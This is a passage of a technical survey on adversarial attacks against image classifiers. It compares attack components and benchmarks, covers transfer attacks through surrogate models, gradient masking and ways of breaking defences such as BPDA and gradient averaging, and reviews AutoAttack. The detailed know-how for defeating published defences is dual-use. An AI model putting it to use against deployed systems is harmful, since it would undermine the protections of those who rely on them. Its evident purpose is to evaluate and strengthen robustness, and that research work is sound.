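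| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.24 | Auto-PGD's optimiser with DLR loss | 0.12 | 50% |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD with DLR loss | 0.24 | Auto-PGD's optimiser with DeepFool's saliency map | 0.22 | 8% |

None of the three winners uses a random start or the tanh change of variables.

The two larger reductions are largely due to weak baselines. JSMA dates from 2015, and the comparison includes no later ℓ0 attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack ran with c fixed at 1 instead of searching for c as usual. DeepFool and FAB did not count as competitors because they never met the 1% threshold.

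The ℓ2 winner is also nearly identical to an existing attack, the ℓ2 version of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. The two differ only in that the Auto-PGD version has a random start, and both needed the same budget of 0.12. Sheatsley and colleagues count the Auto-PGD version as new because they treat Auto-PGD as a known attack only under ℓ∞.

Four ℓ∞ attacks tied at the top, each needing a budget of 0.22. All four used DeepFool's saliency map without a random start, but two used Auto-PGD's optimiser and two used plain gradient steps. DeepFool's map therefore seems to explain the 8% reduction better than the optimiser does.

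### Rankings that do not carry over

Sheatsley and colleagues also ranked the attacks by their whole accuracy curves and checked whether the order held in other settings. They compared rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Under ℓ∞, the ranking was almost the same on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 rankings did not match those for any other dataset under any norm. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to image size, since CIFAR-10 has about four times as many values per image as MNIST. But the CIFAR-10 model was also a much deeper network, which may also have contributed.

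Adversarial training changed the ranking of the attacks even more. The ten best ℓ2 attacks on the ordinary MNIST model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. Ten attacks picked at random would have a median rank of about 288, so these ten did worse than a random choice.

Sheatsley and colleagues picked out this extreme case, and it concerns a single small dataset. It is still a good reason not to choose an attack for a robust model by testing the attack on an ordinary model.

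### What 1,690 tests say about the parts

To find out which parts help, Sheatsley and colleagues tested 1,690 hypotheses of the form "Adam is better than plain gradient steps when the dataset is MNIST". Each test takes pairs of attacks that differ in the part being tested and measures which attack comes closer to the Pareto Ensemble Attack, a composite of the best results at every budget. The effect size is the share of pairs in which the attack with the first option comes closer.

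They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with a significance threshold of about five in a million, because they ran so many tests. On ordinary models, 1,536 of the hypotheses met this threshold. The table shows which options did best.

| Part | Significant tests | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 503 | Adam 50%, plain gradient steps 33%, Auto-PGD's optimiser 16% |
| Loss | 472 | Identity loss 224, cross-entropy 161, Carlini–Wagner loss 87 |
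| Norm used for the step | 205 | ℓ∞ 163, ℓ0 34, ℓ2 8 |
| Saliency map | 187 | No map 131, the two maps together 56 |
| Change of variables | 86 | Off 86 |
| Random start | 83 | On 51, off 32 |

Adam won 50% of the 503 tests, which is about as many as it could have won. Four optimisers make six pairs, and Adam is in only three of them, so it must have won nearly every test it was in. The paper describes all 503 tests as comparisons between Adam and another optimiser, which would mean that Adam lost half of them, but the number of tests fits all six pairs much better.

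The identity loss, which is the logit of the correct class, won nearly all of its tests. The DLR loss won none, even though it was part of the best ℓ0 and ℓ2 attacks on MNIST. One likely reason is that some of the datasets have only two classes, and the modified DLR loss gives the attack no direction on those.

When perturbations were measured under ℓ2, ℓ∞ steps won 21 of the 42 tests, although one would expect ℓ2 steps to do better.

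The tiny p-values can make the results seem more certain than they are. The tests use so many pairs that even a modest advantage is highly significant. For example, in pairs without the change of variables, cross-entropy beat the Carlini–Wagner loss only 61% of the time, and this still passed the significance threshold. The pairs also come from the same few models, so the p-values don't show how well a result would hold for a different network.

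Adversarial training changed only 334 of the 1,690 effect sizes by ten percentage points or more. The largest change concerned the loss function. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy beat DLR in 51% of pairs on the ordinary model and in 96% on the robust one. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy works well on the robust model because adversarial training also used it.

### Adam or shrinking steps?

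Cinà and colleagues reached a different conclusion about optimisers. Nearly all the leading attacks in their comparison normalise the gradient, so its length does not affect the step length. No first-place attack uses a fixed step size, and Adam and momentum appear only occasionally among the leaders.

The two studies asked different questions, and their set-ups had little in common.

| | Cinà and colleagues | Sheatsley and colleagues |
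|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Three image datasets and four others |
| Models | Nine, mostly large and robust | Mostly small, ordinary and adversarially trained |
| Attacks | Existing code, mostly with default settings | 576 combinations in one framework |
| Limit on computation | 2,000 passes per image | 1,000 iterations |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | Shortened search over c | c fixed at 1 |
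| Evidence about parts | What the leading attacks share | Pairs that differ in one part |

All 576 combinations normalise the gradient in some way, so the hypothesis tests can't show whether normalising helps.

Only some of AttackBench's leading attacks use Adam, but this is weak evidence against Adam because the best-known attack that uses it, Carlini–Wagner, has other handicaps, such as its search over c. The hypothesis tests are better evidence because they change one part at a time. But they measure Adam's average performance across combinations, including many poor ones, and the optimizer that does best on average may not be the one the best attack needs.

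Adam may also help by providing some of the damping that other attacks get from shrinking the step size. Suppose an attack uses only the sign of the gradient, and one pixel keeps overshooting its best value, so the sign alternates between 1 and −1. A fixed step would keep moving the pixel back and forth by the same amount. Adam averages recent gradients, which mostly cancel here, so with its usual settings the steps shrink to about 5% of their full length.

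Shrinking the steps doesn't explain everything, because Auto-PGD's optimiser also does this, yet it usually did worse than plain gradient steps in the hypothesis tests. On AttackBench's CIFAR-10 models, Auto-PGD did better than PGD under ℓ∞. The results may differ because the first study used easier problems, where most attacks converged within 100 iterations and smaller steps could help little.

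The evidence that shrinking the step size helps is also weaker than the ranking suggests. The basic iterative method uses a fixed step size, but it scored 94.6 under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, only three points behind the leader, and 98.0 on ImageNet, about one point behind. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD directly with several versions of PGD and also found only a small average gain. Momentum is not rare among the top attacks either, since Auto-PGD uses it and took or shared first place in three of the four ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rankings.

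For a new attack on images, normalising the gradient and reducing the step size are sensible defaults. Adam is worth trying, but the change of variables probably isn't. The best loss depends too much on the model to choose in advance.

### Letting a program choose the parts

If the best combination depends on the model, a program could search for it separately each time. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a tool for this called Adaptive AutoAttack. It chooses from existing attacks, their settings and a range of losses. It can also alter a copy of the model to make it easier to attack. The search works as follows:

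1. **Alter the model.** The tool tries removing layers from the copy or replacing their backward passes with smoother approximations. It keeps the version on which a default Auto-PGD attack does best. An adversarial example counts only if it also fools the original model.
2. **Test many attacks cheaply.** It runs a large number of attacks on a small sample of images and keeps the best quarter.
3. **Narrow the field.** It doubles the sample, tests the remaining attacks again and keeps the best quarter, until it has a winner.
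4. **Add another attack.** It repeats the search on the images that the earlier winners failed to break, so that each new attack covers for the others' weaknesses.

Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 defences. The tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples on ten of them and did about as well or slightly better on the other 14. AutoAttack always runs the same four attacks, whereas an expert would adapt an attack to each defence by hand. The result therefore shows that adapting helps, but not that the tool adapts attacks better than an expert.

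The tool also keeps weak attacks in its search, because some defences are designed to detect adversarial examples and a weak attack can evade the detector. A person might have discarded those attacks too early.

Adaptive AutoAttack can only combine existing parts. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for a new one. Its system, AutoDA, keeps the random walk of Boundary Attack but replaces the rule that proposes the next image. AutoDA generates short random programs from ten basic operations, such as adding two vectors or computing a length. Each program takes the original image, the best adversarial image so far and some random noise, and returns a new candidate.

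Most random programs are useless, so AutoDA filters them before testing. It rejects any program that ignores one of its inputs. It also runs each program on ten examples and rejects it if a candidate is no closer to the original than the current image. AutoDA then tests the remaining programs against very small CIFAR-10 classifiers that each distinguish only two classes and can process more than 60,000 images per second.

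The best programs were simple and worked on much larger CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with and without defenses. Fu and colleagues report that these programs matched or beat the best decision-based attacks of the time. The programs also shared a sequence of operations with existing attacks, which suggests that human designers had already found some of the right ideas.

*L-AutoDA* (2024) uses a language model to write proposal rules for decision-based attacks. It keeps a population of candidate programs, tests each one inside an existing attack and uses the better ones to develop the next generation. Unlike AutoDA's random search, a language model can draw on what people have written about earlier attacks.

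*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests language-model agents on a harder task, breaking published defences on their own. The agents must understand each defence, get its code to work and write an attack that suits it. The best agent succeeded 21% of the time in March 2025. Agents have become far more capable since then, so current ones would probably score much higher.

More recent work has moved towards other targets. *Claudini* (2026) reports that automated research discovered better attack algorithms than the existing ones, but these algorithms target language models, not image classifiers. *DarkLLM* (2026) uses a language model to turn written instructions into perturbations for vision models, but the language model does not design the attack algorithm. For image classifiers, the clearest successes of automated design are still AutoDA's simple programs and Adaptive AutoAttack's gains over a fixed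 set of attacks.

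## How the perturbations differ

Two successful attacks on the same image can produce very different perturbations. They can differ in shape (how the attack distributes the change across the pixels) and in depth (how far past the decision boundary the attacked image ends up). Both affect whether the attacked image also fools other models and how easily a defender can detect it.

### Shape

The norm largely determines the shape of the perturbation. As in the four-pixel example, an ℓ∞ attack changes nearly every value by the same amount, an ℓ2 attack changes some values much more than others, and an ℓ1 or ℓ0 attack changes a few values a lot. Demontis and colleagues compare dense perturbations to a slight blur and sparse ones to salt-and-pepper noise.

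On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ attack typically changes each value by the full 8/255. An ℓ2 attack with the usual budget of 0.5 makes a root-mean-square change of about 2.3/255. If these changes are proportional to a gradient with roughly normally distributed entries, the largest is about 8.5/255.

A perturbation's shape can affect whether an attack works on a particular model. Demontis and colleagues computed perturbations on other models and used them to attack random forests, which are collections of decision trees that check one input value at a time. On handwritten digits, small ℓ2 perturbations fooled the forests, because a dense perturbation is likely to alter a value on every path through a tree. One tree checked whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust in a test on Android malware, where an ℓ1 attack changed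 only a few features. The data differed too, so shape may not fully explain the difference in robustness.

### Depth

How far a perturbation goes past the decision boundary depends on the attacker's objective. As in the toy classifier example, a minimum-norm attack stops at the boundary, while a fixed-budget attack usually goes well past it. However, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a minimum-norm attack, goes deeper when κ is above zero, and Square Attack, a fixed-budget attack, stops at the first wrong label even if it has budget left.

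The loss can also limit the depth. A targeted attack that uses cross-entropy stalls once the model is confident in the target, because the gradient vanishes. Ozbulak and colleagues show that the gradient weakens before that point. As long as every class is below 90% confidence, the gradient is a weighted sum of differences between logit gradients. The weights add up to 1 − p_t, where p_t is the target's probability, so the gradient tends to shrink as the attack raises p_t.

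Taking the sign of the gradient keeps the steps at full length for longer, but the attack still stops once the gradient rounds to zero. A loss based directly on logits avoids this problem, and Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the strength of the Carlini–Wagner attack to that.

The analysis covers only targeted attacks, and untargeted attacks show the reverse pattern. An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the correct class, so the weights add up to 1 − p_y, where p_y is that class's probability. The gradient is weak at the start, when the model is confident and correct, and strong once the label is wrong. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't prevent an untargeted attack from moving the input far past the decision boundary.

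### Comparing the losses on ImageNet

Ozbulak and colleagues tested four losses in the same simple loop, running 1,000 targeted attacks on ResNet-50 for each loss, with 250 steps per attack. Cross-entropy represented L-BFGS, the sign of its gradient represented the basic iterative method, and a margin loss with κ = 20 represented Carlini–Wagner. The fourth loss was the target's logit alone. The experiment left out L-BFGS's curvature estimates and Carlini and Wagner's search over c, so it compared only the losses.

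The first experiment multiplied every gradient, or its sign, by 0.0005. The second rescaled each step so that its absolute changes added up to 5. The table shows the average number of steps before the model output the target label.

| Loss | Steps with equal multiplier | Steps with equal total change | Seconds for 250 steps, equal total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 | 5.6 |
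| Sign of cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 | 5.6 |
| Target logit | 134 | 80 | 5.7 |
| Margin, κ = 20 | 126 | 95 | 5.8 |

The iterative sign attack looked fastest in the first experiment because its steps were much larger. It was slowest in the second, and Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that it is the worst of the three attacks when the amount of perturbation is equal.

This conclusion depends heavily on how they measured the amount of perturbation. They gave every step the same ℓ1 size, and for a small step of fixed ℓ1 size, following the gradient always changes the loss at least as much as following its sign. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the advantage is a factor of π/2, about 1.6. The measured ratio was 2.1 (116 steps to 55). If they had instead fixed the largest change to any value, following the sign would have had the advantage. They found that following the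 sign produced much smaller perturbations under ℓ∞.

The two experiments are also hard to reconcile. If the images had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, each sign step was about 15 times larger in the first experiment than in the second, yet the average number of steps fell only from 116 to 80.

The margin loss took only about 3% longer than the fastest loss, so the Carlini–Wagner attack is slow because of its search, not its loss. Cross-entropy produced the smallest perturbations by average ℓ2 size. However, the target's logit levelled off under cross-entropy and its sign, while it kept rising under the other two losses.

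### Attacking through a surrogate

In a transfer-based attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a surrogate model and applies it to the target without querying the target first. Most of the 30 such attacks that Zheng and colleagues tested build on the basic iterative method. Some randomly resize or otherwise transform the image before computing each gradient. Others add momentum, disrupt features in an intermediate layer of the network, retrain the surrogate, or combine several surrogates.

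On ImageNet, the best untargeted attack was SIA, which applies many different transformations to one image. The best targeted attack was the Bayesian attack, which uses many sampled versions of the surrogate's weights. Zheng and colleagues also tested 98 pairs of attacks, and the best pair, which combined SIA with several surrogates, succeeded 78.5% of the time.

Demontis and colleagues write white-box and transfer-based attacks as the same problem:

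maximise A(x*, y, K) subject to x* ∈ Φ(x).

A measures the attack's success, K is what the attacker knows about the model, and Φ(x) is the set of allowed images. A transfer attacker replaces the unknown parts of K, such as the target's weights, with those of the surrogate. For a small ℓ2 perturbation of size ε, the target's loss then rises by about

ε · ‖∇L‖₂ · cos θ,

where ∇L is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the target's and surrogate's gradients. Transfer therefore depends on how sensitive the target is and how well the two gradients align. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the attacker trained it on different data. If it varies a lot, the attack may find a peak in the loss that exists only in that surrogate.

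They tested these factors on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. The target and surrogate were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images each. Attacks transferred better on average when the surrogate had strong regularisation, a training penalty that makes a model smoother. Training the surrogate on only a fifth of its images made surprisingly little difference. The malware test gave similar results, but all of these models were small and had only two classes.

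### Does a deeper perturbation transfer better?

The toy classifier computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8. Suppose the attacker has a surrogate with the score 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.8. Both give the image (0.5, 0.5) a score of 0.7, and cos θ is 0.96. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the surrogate's label has length 0.14 and lowers the target's score only to 0.028, so the target still classifies the image as "horse". A fixed-budget ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.2 makes up for the imperfect alignment by going past the surrogate's boundary. It lowers the target's score to −0.26, and the target classifies the image as "cat".

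Demontis and colleagues call it "widely acknowledged" that more confident mistakes transfer better. They cite earlier work for this, but their own experiments don't test it because they use only maximum-confidence attacks. Ozbulak and colleagues expect cross-entropy examples to transfer poorly because they are shallow, but they didn't test this either.

The BlackboxBench results only partly support the claim. Every transfer-based attack succeeded more often as ε grew, but a larger ε allows perturbations to be larger as well as deeper. Adding steps at a fixed ε is a better test, because extra steps usually raise the surrogate's loss. For most attacks, transfer stopped improving after about 50 steps. Zheng and colleagues note that iterative attacks tend to overfit the surrogate, so a perturbation that goes deeper on the surrogate may not do so on the target.

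Attacks with momentum did best at 10 steps and got worse with more steps, apparently because they accumulate gradients. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the step size or periodically reset the momentum, 50 steps worked about as well as 10, or better.

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, appear to contradict the claim. They transferred attacks between 20 convolutional networks and report average success rates of 92% to 94% for Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and Boundary Attack, which all end near the boundary, but only 46% for untargeted PGD. Targeted PGD reached 75%, although a targeted attack should be harder.

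The paper doesn't define success for transferred attacks, and these figures would make more sense as the share of images that the target still classified correctly. Small minimum-norm perturbations would then have hardly transferred at all, and untargeted PGD would have transferred best. This reading would also reverse the paper's finding that attacks transfer better from simpler networks. However, it doesn't explain the reported average of 87% for attacks on the original network, which would be far too high for accuracy under a white-box attack.

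### Which models share weaknesses

If transfer depends on alignment, similar models should make good surrogates, but it matters how one measures similarity. Klause and Bunzel compared the networks' internal activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which gives a score from 0 to 1, and found no consistent correlation between CKA and transfer. All their scores fell between 0.32 and 0.57, so there was little variation in which to detect a correlation.

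They also trained a decision tree to predict transfer rates. It predicted the rate to within one percentage point in 96% of cases for targeted black-box attacks and 91% for targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks. For white-box attacks as a group, it did worse than always guessing the average. The tree's inputs included each network's number of layers as well as the similarity score, so it may only have learned the usual rates for particular networks.

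Architecture is not a reliable guide to transfer either. Zheng and colleagues tested all 144 pairings of 12 networks from four families. Attacks transferred fairly well within a family, but also transferred well between ConvNeXt, which uses convolutions, and Swin, which uses attention. A better predictor was "Adversarial Divergence", which compares the distributions of perturbations that fool each model. This finding fits Demontis and colleagues' result for gradient alignment, but it is almost circular, since it amounts to the claim that attacks transfer between models with similar adversarial examples. An attacker would also need some access to the target to measure the divergence.

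### Do interactions explain transfer?

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has proposed a common explanation for why some perturbations transfer better than others. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) divides a perturbation into units, such as pixels or squares on a grid, and measures how much the units depend on one another. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that twelve ways of improving transfer all reduce this dependence.

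Let v(S) be the rise in the loss when the attacker applies only the units in the set S. The *interaction* between units a and b is the average of

v(S ∪ {a, b}) − v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S ∪ {b}) + v(S)

over sets S of the other units, with equal weight for each size of set. It is positive when the two units do more together than separately. For example, if a perturbation has only two units, which raise the loss by 1 and 2 alone and by 5 together, their interaction is 2. For a linear loss, every interaction is zero.

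Computing one interaction exactly requires evaluating the loss on a huge number of sets of units, but the average over all pairs requires only the loss with all the units, with none, with each unit alone and with each unit missing. For a 16 × 16 grid, this takes 514 forward passes.

The group first argues that many small steps move an image further than one large step in directions where the loss curves upwards. With a total step length of 1 and a curvature of 2, many tiny steps move the image (e² − 1)/2 = 3.2 times as far in that direction as a single step does. Interactions are large in the same directions, so multi-step attacks have larger interactions. Earlier work had found that multi-step attacks transfer worse, which led the group to suspect that interactions hurt transfer.

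They tested this on 50 ImageNet images by transferring attacks from two ResNets to two DenseNets and vice versa. They varied the penalty in the attack's objective but kept the ℓ2 size of the perturbations the same. Perturbations with larger interactions transferred worse, and the correlation was strong across the pairs of networks. They also added a penalty on interactions to the attack and report that transfer improved significantly. This is better evidence than the correlation because it changes the interactions directly.

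The claim about all twelve methods is not fully proved. The proofs approximate the loss with a quadratic function, ignore clipping and the sign operation, and assume that the perturbation hardly changes which ReLUs are on. For three methods (SGM, GhostNet and the feature-distribution attack), Zhang and colleagues offer only a rough argument. The results also show only that interactions do not increase, without measuring how much they decrease or how much transfer improves. In BlackboxBench, for example, GhostNet was one of the few methods based on altering the surrogate that didn't do much better than older attacks.

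The explanation of why interactions hurt transfer also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues argue that networks usually agree on the correct class but often disagree on the runner-up, so a perturbation aimed at the surrogate's runner-up may not work on the target. This explanation doesn't apply when there are only two classes, because networks that agree on the correct class must then agree on the runner-up. Yet their proofs for two of the twelve methods, linear backpropagation and the patch-wise attack, cover only the two-class case.

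All of this evidence comes from the group that proposed the explanation. Measuring interactions for the 30 transfer-based attacks in BlackboxBench would be a good independent test.

### Recognising an attack

Someone who has both the original image and the attacked one can sometimes easily tell which attack made the perturbation. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every value by exactly ε, and Square Attack leaves stripes and squares. A perturbation that changes only a dozen values probably comes from an ℓ0 attack. Telling two ℓ2 attacks apart would be much harder. A defender usually has only the attacked image, so they also have to find the perturbation within it.

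Ozbulak and colleagues tested an easier version of this problem, in which networks had to tell attacked images from genuine ones but did not have to identify the attack. They made 50,000 attacked images with each of their four losses, and trained a separate detector for each loss on 47,500 of these and the corresponding originals. The table shows the share of the remaining 2,500 attacked images for each loss that three of the detector architectures caught.

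| Loss | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 30% | 79% | 94% |
| Sign of cross-entropy gradient | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| Target logit | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| Margin, κ = 20 | 75% | 91% | 97% |

The ResNet-152 detectors also recognised 96% to 99% of the genuine images. A single ResNet-152 detector trained on all four losses caught 97% of the attacked images and recognised 99% of the genuine ones. These results may be slightly too favourable. To balance the two groups, Ozbulak and colleagues took three quarters of the genuine images from a larger collection, while all the attacked ones came from the ImageNet validation set, so the detector could have learned some differences between the collections.

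These results suggest that one attack is not enough to evaluate a defence. The AlexNet detectors caught 94% of the images made with the sign but only 30% of those made with cross-entropy itself, even though each detector had trained on the kind of image it had to detect. Detecting an unfamiliar kind would probably be harder still, but Ozbulak and colleagues did not test a detector trained on one loss against images made with another. Adversarial training can also fail against attacks not used in training. The models that Mądry and colleagues trained against large one-step attacks had no robustness to PGD.

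### Size and visibility

Neither a detector's success nor an ℓp norm shows what a person would notice. Rearranging a perturbation's entries or reversing their signs doesn't change its size in any of the four norms. Brightening a whole picture by 8/255 therefore has the same size as randomly brightening or darkening each value by 8/255, but the first looks like a slightly longer exposure and the second adds grain. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet it can change values near sharp edges by almost 1.

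A larger budget tends to make the same attack easier to see. In an example from BlackboxBench, an attack called IAA changed a photograph of a dam until the model labelled it "bubble". As the budget rose towards 0.12, bubble-like patterns became visible. But the norm can't rank perturbations of different shapes by visibility, so that would require showing the images to people.

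## When an attack's assumptions fail

When an attack fails on an image, the result looks the same whether no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed one.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to two decimal places before the toy classifier computes its score, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. PGD without a random start therefore never moves from the image (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.7. With ε = 0.08, no attack could succeed, because the lowest score within the budget is 0.14. The image (0.38, 0.38) would score −0.14 and is within budget when ε = 0.12, but PGD still fails. A search that only compares scores could find that image, because rounding hardly changes the scores.

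This is an example of *gradient masking*. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning gradient masking caused by the defence's own design. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

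### Getting a useful gradient back

Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Athalye and colleagues run that step normally in the forward pass but replace it with a similar smooth function in the backward pass, a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In the rounding example, the attacker can treat the rounded image as equal to the original in the backward pass. The gradient is then (3, 4), and PGD reaches (0.38, 0.38) in two steps of 0.08. Using the smooth function in both passes worked much worse or not at all, because the attack then optimises against a different model.

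Randomness causes a different problem, since a gradient computed for one random choice may not help with the next. Attackers can solve this by averaging gradients over many random choices, as in expectation over transformation. One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack on a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradients reduced the accuracy to 0%.

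Other defences process the image many times before classifying it. Gradients can then shrink to almost nothing or become enormous, as they can in a very deep network. The attacker can sometimes avoid the problem by searching only among images that the processing would leave unchanged.

Gradients can also vanish without any such defence. As the example with logits multiplied by 200 showed, an unsuitable loss is enough.

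### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. None of them could occur if the gradient-based attack always found the best perturbation.

One sign that a white-box attack's assumptions have failed is that a black-box attack beats it, even though a white-box attacker could run the same black-box attack. For example, one defence encoded each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% under a black-box attack that used adversarial examples made for another model. A stronger white-box attack, BPDA, reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

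A single-step attack that beats an iterative one is also suspicious, because an iterative attacker could take the same step and stop. The iterative attack has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss. This can happen on undefended models too, as in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet tests at large budgets.

With no limit on the perturbation, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports an iterative attack with momentum that left a network with 16% accuracy at ε = 255/255. The attack maximised cross-entropy, and the paper attributes its failure to gradient masking.

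Another sign is that random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries for example, finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. The gradient is then probably misleading. The last sign is that the attack's success rate does not rise as the budget grows, as in one of DEEPSEC's MNIST tests.

Comparing different kinds of attack can help distinguish gradient masking from robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct each image. The Hyperprior defence did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA. The CRDR defence stayed robust under all of these attacks, and those using its true gradients were the strongest or close to it, as one would expect from a model that is actually robust.

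But a warning sign doesn't show how much an attack has missed. On one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack left 93.97% accuracy and the best white-box attack left 94.88%, which is the first warning sign. Yet a mathematical proof guarantees that the model's robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, so the white-box attack overstated it by at most 1.56 percentage points.

The absence of warning signs doesn't rule out gradient obfuscation either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the network. They found that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs miss some cases.

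### Finding the fault

Pintor and colleagues developed six indicators that look for faults in the attack's own run.

| Fault | Indicator | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Noisy or random gradient | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random choices or nearby points |
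| Returning the wrong image | An earlier image succeeded but the returned one does not | Return the best image |
| Too few steps or a poor step size | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Change the number or size of the steps |
| Attacking a simplified copy of the defence | The image fools the copy but not the real model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
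| Getting stuck in a flat region | The attack fails even with no limit on perturbation size | Change the loss |

The third fault is that the PGD attack in the four libraries returned the last image. Similarly, AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example. This is a mistake when the tester wants to try the perturbation on another model, because the discarded perturbation might have fooled that model.

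Pintor and colleagues repeated the flawed evaluations of seven defences, ran two versions of Auto-PGD, and then repaired the original attacks. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images per defence.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Keeping only the largest outputs in each layer (k-WTA) | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
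| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on how predictions change nearby | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with an extra output layer | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Extra class for rejecting suspicious images | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The ensemble seemed robust only because the original attack stopped after ten steps. With 100 steps, the ensemble's accuracy fell to zero. The original test of JPEG compression ran DeepFool on the undefended network and then tried the resulting images on the defended one. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so compression could easily undo the change. The test of the k-WTA defence had several faults. The gradients were noisy, and on 23% of the images PGD found an adversarial example but returned a later image that didn't fool the classifier. The repaired attack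 averaged the gradient over 2,000 nearby points at each step.

Neither loss worked best on every defence. DLR broke defensive distillation, where cross-entropy failed completely, but cross-entropy did far better on the two defences that detect or reject attacks. Choosing the better loss for each defence would bring accuracy to 3% or less on four of the seven. The other three would keep accuracies of 12%, 28% and 51%, so the attacks on them needed a repair designed for the specific fault.

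The figures for defensive distillation are a little uncertain, because Pintor and colleagues give the budget as 0.5 in one place and 0.3 in another. Near-zero accuracy would be unsurprising at 0.5, but Carlini and Wagner had already broken this defence with much smaller changes.

The indicators flagged six defended models, but not an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one, whose accuracies under attack were 0% and 48%. Even with no limit on perturbation size, Auto-PGD failed on two to ten of the ten images checked for each of the six models. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

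That may be too harsh, since an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still work well at ε = 8/255. Under Auto-PGD, one of the six kept 59% accuracy with cross-entropy and 55% with DLR, close to the 59.53% that Croce and Hein measured with four attacks on all 10,000 test images. Another of the six gave a much more suspicious result. It kept 90% accuracy under both losses, and the unlimited attack failed on all ten of its images.

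### AutoAttack as a designed mixture

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for testers who don't want to tune an attack for each model. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once;
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, run against nine wrong classes;
- the targeted version of FAB, which minimises distance, also run against nine classes; and
- Square Attack, a random search, with 5,000 queries.

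Each gradient-based run has 100 steps. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The targeted DLR loss uses the third- and fourth-largest logits, so it needs at least four classes.

The table shows robust accuracy for five CIFAR-10 models, each named after its paper's lead author. Pang's is the model on which cross-entropy had done much worse than DLR, and Xiao's is the k-WTA defence.

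| Model | Published claim | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0% | 0% | 35.82% | 0% |
| Chan | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Kim | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Carmon | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |

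On Xiao's model, FAB failed on every correctly classified image, while Square Attack beat every gradient-based attack. On Carmon's model, Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks, as expected when gradients are useful.

The attacks also succeed on different images. On Kim's model, the four together reduced accuracy to 34.22%, more than a point lower than the best single attack did. Targeted DLR was the most dependable, never falling more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model. The largest gaps were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy.

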